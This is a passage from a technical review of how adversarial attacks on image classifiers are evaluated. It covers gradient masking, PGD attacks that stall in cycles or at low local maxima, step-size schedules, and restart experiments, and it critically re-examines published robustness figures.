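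Averaging helps because the noisy copies land on many different pieces, so the accidents of any one piece tend to cancel out. It matters what the attacker averages, though. Imagine a loss in one variable that falls by 0.01 over every interval of length 0.01 and then jumps up by 0.03. Its slope is −1 wherever it has one, but over longer distances the loss rises at a rate of 2. Averaging gradients gives −1 however many copies the attacker uses. Comparing loss values gives the right answer, because the values include the jumps. For noise δ with standard deviation σ, the estimate is

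g = average of [L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] · δ / (2σ²).

This estimates the gradient of the averaged loss, which is smooth even where L jumps. Tramèr and colleagues had expected an attack based on such differences to work. The formula they print, however, averages gradients, which can work only if the slopes of the pieces also follow the broad trend.

Pintor and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 100 images. They also tested a defence by Guo and colleagues that applies a random geometric transformation to each image before classifying it. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

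| Attack | k-WTA | Random input transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 67% | 32% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 35% | 12% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 28% | 12% |
| Averaged gradients, with other repairs | 9% | 0% |

Part of the original 67% came from the bookkeeping error in common PGD code, which hid successful attacks on 23% of the images. Counting those successes would have lowered the figure to 44%. The repaired attack counted them, ran for more steps and averaged over 2,000 noisy copies. The loss was still improving on 6% of the images, and even with no limit on the size of the change, the attack failed on two of the ten images that Pintor and colleagues checked. They concluded that more steps or more smoothing could lower the 9% further, which fits Tramèr and colleagues' result with ten times as many copies.

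The 0.16% also means that k-WTA undid the benefit of adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a network doesn't learn to withstand a stronger attack if the one used in training can't reliably find adversarial examples.

### Shattered and stochastic gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences of this sort and called the problem obfuscated gradients, another name for gradient masking. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports that the work by Athalye and colleagues and another from the same year broke most of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

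A network has shattered gradients when one of its parts has no usable derivative, either because the part is not differentiable or because computing the derivative is numerically unstable, as with the saturated softmax of a distilled network. It has stochastic gradients when its calculations involve randomness. k-WTA fits neither description neatly. It is deterministic, but Pintor and colleagues group it with the stochastic cases because its gradient varies so much between nearby points. Its loss at random points very close to the image differed from its loss at the image by 41% on average, compared with 2% for an ordinary network and 0.06% for an adversarially trained one. For random input transformations the difference was 100%, the highest value the measure allows.

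With random transformations, each gradient is correct for the transformation that the network happened to draw, but the network will draw a different one next time. The attacker can average over many draws:

gradient of the expected loss ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇L_r(x), summed over n random draws r.

Averaging gradients is sound here, unlike in the sawtooth example, because for any fixed draw the loss has no jumps. Pintor and colleagues averaged over 200 samples and reduced accuracy to 0%. The original evaluation also had a simpler fault, in that its attack took ten steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031 and so could not reach the edge of the budget from the original image.

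Shattered gradients need a different fix. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero, which makes the whole input gradient zero. But rounding changes each pixel by at most 0.05. The attacker can therefore run the real network forwards, rounding included, and compute the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged, which gives that step a derivative of 1. Tramèr and colleagues describe the general method, backward pass differentiable approximation, in which the attacker replaces the problematic layer with a similar differentiable function on the backward pass only.

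Pintor and colleagues attacked a defence that compresses images with JPEG and adds an output layer that distorts the gradients. When they generated adversarial images on the network without these two parts and then tested them on the full defence, robust accuracy was between 51% and 74%, depending on the attack. It fell to 1% when they approximated both parts on the backward pass and optimised for confident misclassifications.

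Xiao and colleagues had considered this attack on k-WTA and expected it to fail. They knew of no smooth function that approximates a k-WTA network, and an attacker would need an approximation in every layer, so the errors would build up. Averaging over noisy copies avoided the problem because it doesn't require replacing the activation function.

### Logit pairing and low peaks

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed logit pairing in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* as a training penalty that grows with the difference between the logits of two images. Adversarial logit pairing compares each training image with its adversarial version, and clean logit pairing compares unaltered images. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing add little computation because they need no attack during training. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial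 logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) used a targeted attack to reduce the accuracy of a network trained with adversarial logit pairing to 0.6%. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that PGD succeeded once it had enough steps. The network's loss surface was bumpier than those of the comparison networks, and its gradients were small near the starting point.

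Mosbach and colleagues tested all three methods with different step sizes, numbers of steps and restarts. The table gives some of their results on 1,000 MNIST images with a budget of 76.5/255, or 0.3. The default attack took 40 steps of 2.55/255, and the stronger one took 200 steps of 50/255.

| Training method | Default attack, one run | Stronger attack, one run | Stronger attack, 10,000 restarts |
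|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training alone | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

In the default attack, a pixel could move at most 102/255 in total, but its two limits are 153/255 apart, so a pixel that started near one limit could not reach the other. The stronger attack could cross that distance in four steps, and its larger steps could carry it over small bumps in the loss surface.

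The last two columns use the same steps and differ only in the number of restarts. For logit squeezing, 34% of the test images withstood a single run but were misclassified after at least one of the 10,000 runs. These images had adversarial examples within the budget, but the single run stopped at a local maximum where the loss was too low to change the label. Plots of the loss around test images showed many local maxima for networks trained with clean logit pairing, logit squeezing and some forms of adversarial logit pairing. In ordinary networks, runs from different random starts tend to reach similar final losses.

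Mosbach and colleagues also recorded the final cross-entropy of all 10,000 runs on single images, using the network trained with clean logit pairing. They marked the value −ln(0.1), about 2.3, above which an image must be misclassified, because the true class has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine classes has a higher one. On some images, only a few starting points led to a loss that high. An evaluator using 20 restarts would probably have recorded these images as robust.

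SPSA, which estimates the slope from loss values at random nearby points instead of using the network's gradients, did not solve the problem. A single run left accuracy at 44.8% for clean logit pairing and 54.1% for logit squeezing, so it was more effective than the default PGD attack but less effective than one run of the stronger version. An attacker can use a better slope estimate against a k-WTA network, where the gradient is misleading, but when the slope is accurate and leads to a low local maximum of the loss, the attack has to start from a different point.

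The results were similar on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. Accuracy fell from 27.0% to 1.7% for logit squeezing and from 2.8% to 0.0% for clean logit pairing. On Tiny ImageNet, Mosbach and colleagues tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% with 10 steps to 10.0% with 400 longer steps, and to 3.6% with 100 restarts.

Adversarial logit pairing withstood attacks better than the methods that need less computation in some settings. Engstrom and colleagues had tested only one ImageNet network, trained on clean examples, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining the logit pairing penalty with training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. On MNIST, adding the penalty to such a mixture raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.2% to 89.9%, but adding it to training on adversarial images only lowered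 accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains came from real robustness or from a distorted loss surface that their attack had not fully overcome.

### Reinforcement learning and unstable gradients

A claim in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) raises the same question. Zou, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. For each training image, the network picks a label at random, half the time from its own predicted probabilities and otherwise uniformly from all the classes. It receives a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong.

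This method amounts to cross-entropy training that skips images at random, most often those for which the network gives the true class a low probability. The loss is −log p_a if the chosen label a is correct and zero otherwise, so a correct label produces the usual cross-entropy update and a wrong one produces no update. With ten classes, the probability of an update is 0.05 + 0.5p_y, where p_y is the network's probability for the true class. The networks also trained for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the ordinary ones, so longer training may explain some of the difference between them.

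In the main result, for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, PGD left the ordinary network at 5.00% accuracy and the one trained by reinforcement learning at 55.77%. The latter's accuracy on unaltered images was only about two points lower. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference in robustness to the gradients. On the ordinary network, successive attack gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the network trained by reinforcement learning, the similarity was low and sometimes fell to about −0.2, so one step partly undid the last. Its gradients were also smaller, so each step raised the loss by less.

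Their own results show that most of the 55.77% is masking. The attack limited the straight-line distance from the original image to 7.0. In an appendix, Zou and colleagues report that another attack on the same kind of network, with a per-pixel budget of 16/255, left 4.18% accuracy. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 16/255 moves an image a straight-line distance of (16/255) · √3072, or about 3.5. Every image within the second attack's budget was therefore also within the first's, so the network's true accuracy within a distance of 7.0 can be no higher than about 4%.

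The attack was also weak on some ordinary networks, leaving an undefended ResNet-18 with 46.08% accuracy. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the smoother representations of deeper networks. A failed attack is a better explanation than a robust network, because Xiao and colleagues had already reduced an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0.0% using PGD with a per-pixel limit of 0.031, which keeps the Euclidean length of any change to at most about 1.7.

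Zou and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning alone does not remove adversarial examples. In the same test, the six-layer network's accuracy was 48.84% on images made with its own gradients but only 8.29% on images made on the ordinary network. Under AutoAttack, its advantage over the ordinary network almost vanished, with accuracies of 16.71% against 15.42% for the attack on cross-entropy and 11.96% against 11.6% for Square Attack.

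Their case for real robustness rests on combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combined network kept 36.27% accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, compared with 24.87% for standard training with the same adversarial images. It also did better under the Square Attack (32.41% against 19.55%), which doesn't use gradients, so hidden gradients cannot directly explain the difference. The advantage was smaller elsewhere, and on CIFAR-100 the combined network was slightly worse under the cross-entropy attack (17.95% against 19.02%). On the ImageNet subset, its accuracy on unaltered images was 12 points lower.

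The combined network also shows signs of gradient masking. Its accuracy was 46.91% under PGD with its own gradients, but only 22.56% on images made by attacking the network given conventional adversarial training. Any transferred image that fools the combined network is an adversarial example, so at least half of the images that withstood the direct attack were not robust.

According to Pintor and colleagues, RobustBench applies a similar check. It flags an evaluation if the gradient-free Square Attack, usually the weaker method, lowers accuracy more than AutoAttack's gradient attacks do. Pintor and colleagues warn that the flag can miss flawed evaluations, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is hard.

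Zou and colleagues did not design attacks specifically for networks trained by reinforcement learning, leaving that to future work. Because the gradients they measured were unstable, averaging gradients, as in the attack that broke k-WTA, is worth trying. Attacks should also use thousands of restarts, since some runs may stall at low peaks. Training an ordinary network for 2,000 passes would show how much of the effect comes from the rewards. If the combined network kept its lead over standard adversarial training under all of these attacks, with the same budget throughout, masking would be a much less likely explanation.

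## Fixed step sizes and attacks that repeat themselves

Attacks on networks trained with logit pairing got stuck at low peaks of the loss. An attack with a fixed step size can also stall by moving between the same few images for the rest of the run, without settling at any peak.

### A cycle along one pixel

Suppose an attack may change a single pixel by up to 0.1 in either direction, and a change of u gives the margin

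g(u) = 0.02 − |u − 0.06|.

The margin peaks at u = 0.06 and is positive for every u between 0.04 and 0.08, so a fifth of the allowed range fools the classifier. An attack with a step of 0.1 starts from the original image at u = 0, where the margin is −0.04 and the slope is positive. The first step therefore goes to u = 0.1, past the peak, where the margin is −0.02 and the slope is negative. The second step goes back to 0, and the attack alternates between these two correctly classified images for as long as it runs. A step of 0.05 would have fooled the classifier on the first move, because the margin at u = 0.05 is +0.01.

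The same thing happens on trained networks. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out that each PGD step depends only on the current image. If the attack returns to an earlier image, it computes the same gradient and repeats the same steps from there. None of the images on that path fooled the classifier the first time, so the run can never succeed.

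The sign function makes such returns possible because every pixel moves by the same amount at each step. If the attack starts at the original image and uses a step of ε/4, the change to each pixel can take only nine values, from −ε to ε in increments of ε/4 (ignoring the limits at 0 and 1). The attack therefore moves on a finite grid and must eventually repeat itself. However, the grid for a CIFAR-10 image has 9^3072 points, so this argument alone doesn't explain why attacks repeat themselves within a few dozen steps.

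The better explanation is that most pixels soon stop moving. On one CIFAR-10 network, Doldo and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the signs of successive gradients settled at about 0.7, while the signs two steps apart became identical. For lists of +1s and −1s, a similarity of 0.7 means that 85% of the signs agree. A pixel whose derivative always has the same sign must be at its limit, because otherwise it would keep moving in one direction and the image could never recur. So roughly 2,600 of the 3,072 pixels were stuck at their limits and the rest were moving back and forth.

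This also explains why Doldo and colleagues saw cycles only on the boundary of the budget. They suspect that the reason is geometric, since nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional cube lies close to its surface. A more direct reason is that a cycle in the interior would have no pixel at its limit, so each of the 3,072 derivatives would have to change sign during the cycle.

Most of the cycles had two images. Cycles of four or more images were more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, whose images have far more pixels. In a two-image cycle, the pixels that change are not at the limits their derivatives point to, so the first-order measure c(x) is positive and neither image is a constrained local maximum. A shorter step from either image would raise the objective.

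### Detecting the cycle

To stop such runs early, Doldo and colleagues record every image the attack visits. After each step, their program checks whether the label has changed, in which case the attack has succeeded. If not, it checks whether the image is already on the record. If it is, the program ends the run as a failure. Otherwise, it adds the image and continues.

Storing thousands of full images would take too much memory, so the program stores a short code for each. Computing that code from all the pixels was slow because the data had to leave the graphics processor. The faster version multiplies the perturbation by a fixed list of random numbers, adds up the results and stores the total. Two different images could in principle give the same total and wrongly end a run, but the reported accuracy was the same with and without the check for repeats on all 12 networks tested.

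The 12 networks were adversarially robust models from RobustBench, and the attack took up to 1,000 steps of ε/4. The check saved up to 96% of the steps, and between 42% and 92% on the five ImageNet networks. It saved less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 networks, because more than half of the failed runs used all 1,000 steps without repeating an image. Where cycles formed quickly, the median failed run ended after 33 to 88 steps.

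Successful attacks were much shorter. On an undefended ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the median attack needed three steps of ε/4. In three steps, a pixel starting from its original value can move only three-quarters of the way to its limit, so at least half of the attacks succeeded with a perturbation smaller than the budget allowed. The median successful attack on the robust networks also took two or three steps. Doldo and colleagues note that three common software libraries still run every step because they do not check for success along the way.

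Once an attack starts to cycle, further steps only revisit the same images, but this does not prove that the original image is safe. Doldo and colleagues mostly describe cycling as something that happens to robust images. In their illustration, the nearest adversarial example lies outside the budget, and the attack oscillates on the budget's boundary as it steps towards that example. The attack oscillates in the same way in the one-pixel example, even though there are adversarial examples between the two images it visits, so the record of visited images does not distinguish the two cases.

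In one test, the attack restarted from a new random point whenever it detected a cycle. On a CIFAR-100 network where nearly every failed run had ended in a cycle, this lowered robust accuracy from 48.19% to 47.85%. The first run had therefore missed adversarial examples within the perturbation budget for at least 34 of the 10,000 test images.

### Auto-PGD and shorter steps

Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, is meant to avoid this kind of stall by shortening its steps. It begins with a step η of 2ε, long enough to carry a pixel from one limit to the other. At each step it first computes an ordinary PGD move z and then mixes it with the previous move:

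z = P[ x(k) + η · sign(∇L(x(k))) ]

x(k+1) = P[ x(k) + 0.75 (z − x(k)) + 0.25 (x(k) − x(k−1)) ].

The last term, called momentum, makes the next image depend on the previous two, so a single repeated image no longer guarantees that the run will repeat.

Croce and Hein also set checkpoints at which the attack reviews its progress. In a run of 100 steps, their formula gives checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves its step size at a checkpoint if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last one raised the objective. It also halves the step size if it did not do so at the last checkpoint and the best objective value has not improved since then. Croce and Hein included this second rule to prevent cycles. After each halving, the attack returns to the best image it has found.

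On the one-pixel example, with 100 steps, Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 0.2 and at first does no better than PGD. Momentum changes the cycle but doesn't end it, and the run settles into moving between values of u near 0.1, −0.033 and 0.033, none of which fools the classifier. By the first checkpoint, only 8 of the 22 steps have raised the margin, so the attack halves its step size to 0.1 and returns to its best image so far, u = 0.0375. The next step reaches about 0.069, which fools the classifier.

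Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that was most often best, so the usual gain was modest. Most of Auto-PGD's losses came on networks where a large fixed step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein think these networks have masked gradients, and that PGD with such long steps is in effect a partly informed random search.

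Doldo and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They ran both attacks with cross-entropy loss and at most 500 steps per image, which Auto-PGD split among five starts. The table gives the robust accuracies and the average number of steps that fixed-step PGD took on images where it failed to fool the classifier; Auto-PGD always took 500.

| Network | Auto-PGD | Fixed-step PGD | Steps per failure, fixed-step PGD |
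|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Improving_edm | 56.48% | 45.02% | 495 |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.46% | 38.93% | 41 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.41% | 48.19% | 37 |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_trades | 51.01% | 40.30% | 495 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon2019 | 69.35% | 62.02% | 345 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 70.09% | 59.05% | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 58.38% | 59.61% | 35 |

Fixed-step PGD did better on five of the seven networks, but the four large gaps are hard to believe. Doldo and colleagues measured 69.35% with Auto-PGD on the Carmon2019 network. Pintor and colleagues measured 59% with the same attack and loss, though on only 100 images, and Croce and Hein measured 59.53% with all of AutoAttack. This suggests that something went wrong when Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on that network, and perhaps on the other three with large gaps. On the remaining three networks, Auto-PGD was ahead by 0.47 points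 on one and 1.23 on another, and behind by 0.22 on the third.

That still supports a weaker form of their claim, that fixed-step PGD often comes close to Auto-PGD with a fraction of the computation. Their objection to the original comparison is also fair. Croce and Hein gave PGD five runs of 100 steps, and many of those steps may have repeated the same cycle of points. With cycle detection, PGD could have used those steps for new starts.

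### Runs that end too early

Some published evaluations used so few steps, or such short ones, that the attack stopped before reaching a peak or a cycle. For example, the evaluation of ensemble diversity, a defence that trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, used ten steps of ε/10. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that an attack starting at the original image had done better than PGD from a random start, which is unusual. The reason may be that PGD, like the default attack on logit pairing, could not move every pixel from a random start to the opposite limit.

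Tramèr and colleagues repaired the attack one setting at a time, using a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and increasing it to 250 lowered it to 10%, but more steps than that made no difference. Attacking each image three times lowered accuracy to 7%. For the remaining images, they switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the edge of the misclassified region back towards it. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times lowered it to 0%. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from the step size and the number of steps, but for some images PGD had converged and still missed adversarial examples.

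Pintor and colleagues reduced the same defence's accuracy under attack from 48% to 0% on 100 images just by increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100. They state a budget of 8/255 for their CIFAR-10 tests, about three times as large, which may be why they didn't need another attack.

The evaluation of TWS, the defence from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, left out the sign function, so tiny gradients produced tiny steps. If a pixel's derivative is 0.0001 and the step size is 0.01, 50 steps move the pixel by only 0.00005, whereas a single sign step would move it by 0.01. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the evaluation, the loss was still improving on 74% of images at the end of the run.

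The drop from 77% to 1% after their repairs doesn't show how much the sign function contributed, because they also doubled the number of steps. They tested only one of TWS's several detectors, so the 1% doesn't measure the full defence.

No single number of steps suits every image. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran Auto-PGD for 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the step at which it found its best value. That step varied widely between images and often came after AutoAttack's default limit of 100. They conclude that the default stops many runs too early.

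That conclusion needs some caution, because Auto-PGD sets its checkpoints at fractions of the total number of steps. A 500-step run keeps its initial step size until at least step 110, whereas a 100-step run can first reduce it at step 22. The longer run therefore searches more thoroughly but also takes longer to settle, so the best values it finds late in the run don't show where a 100-step run would have ended. Croce and Hein did find that longer runs reach higher losses.

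Liang and colleagues propose a solver that stops when the image nearly meets the conditions for a local maximum and stays within the perturbation budget to a set tolerance. If the solver reaches its step limit first, the evaluator knows the result is unfinished. A run that meets the stopping criteria may still have found only a low local maximum.

### Steps that shrink on a schedule

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) explains why sign steps need not converge. The sign of a derivative g is g/|g|, so a sign step of size α is the same as ordinary gradient ascent with a step size of α/|g|. Near a smooth peak the derivative shrinks, which would normally shorten the steps. Dividing by |g| cancels this, so the pixel keeps moving by α with every step.

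The remedy that they derive from this is to divide by an average of past gradients instead of the current one and to reduce the step size over time. One version, AdaGrad, moves each pixel at step t by

(α/√t) · g / √(average of g² so far).

On the one-pixel example, g is always +1 or −1, so the average is 1 and the moves are 0.1, 0.071, 0.058 and so on. The attack still overshoots at first, but it reaches u = 0.041 on its sixth step and succeeds.

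A follow-up, *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), requires that the multiplier on each pixel's gradient never increase. It proves that an attack with momentum then approaches the highest loss at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The proof assumes that the loss is concave over the whole budget, so any local maximum is also the highest point. It rules out endless cycling under that assumption, but it does not show that an attack can avoid getting stuck at a lower local maximum when the loss is not concave.

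Tao and colleagues mainly test transfer attacks. With ordinary sign steps, the success rate on a second network fell from 37.1% after 2 steps to 15.5% after 20. They attribute the decline to overshooting and oscillation. But they describe the usual step size as ε/T, so a longer run takes shorter steps and should overshoot less. A likelier cause is that the extra steps overfit the perturbation to the first network.

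Shrinking the steps helped attacks transfer to other networks. Adding the rule to a standard momentum attack on a ResNet-50 raised success on a second network from 59.4% to 67.2%, and on a third from 36.3% to 41.3%. Success on the ResNet-50 was 100% with and without the rule, so these results don't show whether shrinking steps would help attacks that stall on robust networks.

### Reading the loss curve

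An evaluator can recognise some stalls from a plot of the loss alone. A curve that never leaves its starting value suggests a zero gradient, and one still rising at the last step suggests the run ended too early. Cycles are easy to miss. In the one-pixel example, the margin alternates between −0.04 and −0.02, which would be obvious on a plot of that single run. But if the program plots the best value so far, the curve is flat at −0.02 from the first step, as it would be at a local maximum. Pintor and colleagues' convergence check uses the best value so far, so it would count this run as converged.

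Averaging the loss over many images also hides cycles, because one image's loss may rise while another's falls. The record of visited images identifies a cycle for certain, and a positive c(x) rules out a local maximum.

Durgule's finding that networks of very different robustness had similar average loss curves is based on two networks, one trained with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Averaged over 3,000 images each, their final losses were close, at 0.388 and 0.440. He contrasts these losses with the networks' robust accuracies of 8% and 68%.

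Durgule compares those losses, recorded at a budget of 0.1, with accuracies of 8% and 68% at a budget of 0.2. At 0.1 the networks scored 73% and 75%, so similar loss curves went with similar accuracies. He also recorded runs at 0.2, and their curves would be the proper test of his claim, but he presents only the curves for 0.1.

The mismatch also weakens his finding that the step at which the label first changes separates the two networks more clearly. At a budget of 0.1, PGD with three restarts fooled the first network on only about 15% of the images it had classified correctly, and the second on 11%, so any difference in when the attacks succeeded was measured only on those images.

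His measurements of gradient direction are more reliable. At the first step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.758 on the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 on the one trained at 0.2. The two networks were almost equally accurate under attack at that budget, so an erratic gradient at the start of a run was a poor predictor of whether the attack would succeed. He tested only one small architecture on one dataset of greyscale images.

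## One hundred thousand restarts and the height of local maxima

An attack that takes enough steps of a suitable length usually settles near a local maximum of the loss, and a run from another starting point may settle near a different one. Which maximum a run reaches hardly matters if they all have about the same loss, but if a few are much higher than the rest, a single run does not reliably show how high the loss can get within the perturbation budget.

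Mądry and colleagues measured how much the heights of the local maxima vary. Earlier researchers had considered maximising the loss intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation, which leads to one-step attacks such as the fast gradient sign method.

### The restart experiment

Mądry and colleagues attacked five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, each on two networks, one trained normally and one adversarially. For each image and network, they ran PGD from each of 100,000 random points inside the budget until the cross-entropy levelled off, for a total of two million runs.

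For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers. These losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. In separate plots of 20 runs per image, the loss rose similarly from every starting point and levelled off after a few steps.

The runs reached similar loss values at different points. The final images were about as far apart as random points in the cube, and the angles between their perturbations were close to 90 degrees, as is typical of unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space. Along the straight line between two final images, the loss was highest at the ends and dipped in the middle, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step from that image would have moved away from them.

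The distances and angles also give a rough idea of where the runs stopped. For an image with n pixels, a random point in the cube is about ε√(n/3) from the centre and a corner is ε√n away. If all the runs had ended in corners at right angles to each other, their endpoints would have been about 1.7 times as far apart as random points. The measured distances were shorter, which suggests that many pixels stopped before reaching their limits.

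PGD may have left some pixels at their random starting values on the adversarially trained MNIST network. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer did little more than apply brightness thresholds. If a pixel stays below every threshold for all perturbations within the budget, its derivative is zero and PGD doesn't change it. Two runs can therefore end at images that differ only in pixels that don't affect the network's output. But such pixels can't explain the dip in loss between the final images, so at least some of the maxima were distinct.

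### The first-order conjecture

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on input gradients, will find much higher maxima than PGD does. If the conjecture is right, a network that withstands PGD will withstand all first-order attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can break it.

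Their other tests supported the conjecture. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts reduced accuracy to 89.3%, further than any other attack they tried. PGD on a margin loss reduced it to 94.0%, and adversarial images made on other networks left it at 95% or higher.

They also acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, and argued only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them. If each run had a 3 in 100,000 chance of ending at such a maximum, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100,000 runs. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that more than about 0.003% of starting points on those ten images lead to such maxima, but it puts no upper limit on their loss. In the ten-pixel version of the constructed example with a narrow corner, 100,000 restarts would have about a one in 40 million chance of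 finding the corner.

### Maxima above and below the decision boundary

What a narrow cluster means in practice depends on where it lies relative to the decision boundary, the set of images where the margin is zero. With ten classes, as in the logit pairing experiments, a cross-entropy above about 2.3 guarantees a wrong label. A cross-entropy below ln 2, or about 0.69, guarantees the correct label because the true class has probability above 0.5. Between these values, the label depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes.

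On a normally trained network, the whole cluster usually lies above 2.3, so every run succeeds and a higher maximum elsewhere would not change the result. If the whole cluster lies below 0.69, every run fails, and the label can change only at a maximum outside the cluster. A single maximum where the label does change would make the evaluator's verdict wrong. Agreement between runs is therefore least informative on robust networks, where evaluators most want to rely on it.

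When the cluster lies near the boundary, small differences in height determine whether an attack succeeds. On the same MNIST network, accuracy was 91.8% after one run of 100 steps and 89.3% after 20 restarts, so for about 250 of the 10,000 test images, the first run failed and a later one succeeded. Restarts made a much larger difference on networks trained with logit pairing, so local maxima of similar height are not a general property of neural networks.

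Adversarial training also affects which maxima an attack finds. It lowers the loss at the images the training attack produces but has no direct effect on the loss at other images. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a CIFAR-10 network on images made with the fast gradient sign method. The network's accuracy was 95.1% under that attack, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered images. Seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0% by finding adversarial examples around every test image it had classified correctly.

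PGD from random starts is far more varied, so training against it should leave fewer weaknesses. Still, the restart experiment tested the adversarially trained networks with the same attack used to train them, so independent evidence had to come from other attacks.

### Later attacks on the same models

In *mnist challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited researchers to attack a second MNIST network, trained in the same way from a different random seed. They first kept its weights secret, then released them in October 2017 and opened a leaderboard for attacks that used them. The table gives some of the results at a budget of 0.3.

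| Attack | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Gradient attack on the logit difference, best target class | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

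The best attack lowered accuracy by 4.52 points compared with a single run of PGD, and 50 restarts account for 2.90 of those points. Nearly four years of further work added only 1.62 points, or 162 images. On this network the conjecture was close to right, although later gradient attacks found adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

The gradient-free Square Attack fooled the network on at least 137 images where 50 restarts of PGD had failed. This suggests some gradient masking, which would be consistent with the first-layer thresholds if this network learned them too. Two of the attacks in the table that nearly matched or beat Square Attack changed how PGD searches. MultiTargeted runs a targeted attack on each wrong class, and Output Diversified Initialization chooses starting points that spread out the network's outputs.

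The CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern. According to *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), one 20-step run with a budget of 8/255 left an adversarially trained network with 47.04% accuracy. Ten restarts lowered this to 45.21%, and the best attack submitted by August 2018 lowered it to 44.71%.

These changes are small for this field. When Croce and Hein tested published defences with AutoAttack, accuracy fell more than 30 points below the reported figure in 8 of 49 cases. PGD therefore predicted the results of later attacks well for networks trained against PGD, but not for defences in general. A newer example on RobustBench, a CIFAR-10 model from June 2024, has 72.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. Auto-PGD lowers this to 68.94% when it replaces part of the model with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass.

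Each row of the MNIST leaderboard records one submitted set of images, so the network's accuracy could fall below 88.00% if an image counted as misclassified whenever any submission fooled the network on it.

### Different seeds and different perturbations

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, August 2026) also claims that attack problems have many optima. It proposes such attacks as a test for global optimisation methods, which try to find the highest point of a function with many peaks. The attacks are black-box: they use the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients. The objective is cross-entropy minus a penalty of α times the squared length of the perturbation.

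Zarzecki and Arabas used a simple local search that starts from the original image. It repeatedly picks a pixel at random, raises its value by a fixed step, and keeps the change if the objective does not fall. As soon as the label is wrong, it stops raising pixels and goes through the changed ones one by one, reducing each as far as it can without restoring the correct label. They ran this search with many random seeds per image, 1,000 according to the text and 100 according to some captions. Because the runs ended at different perturbations with different objective values, Zarzecki and Arabas concluded that the problem has many local optima.

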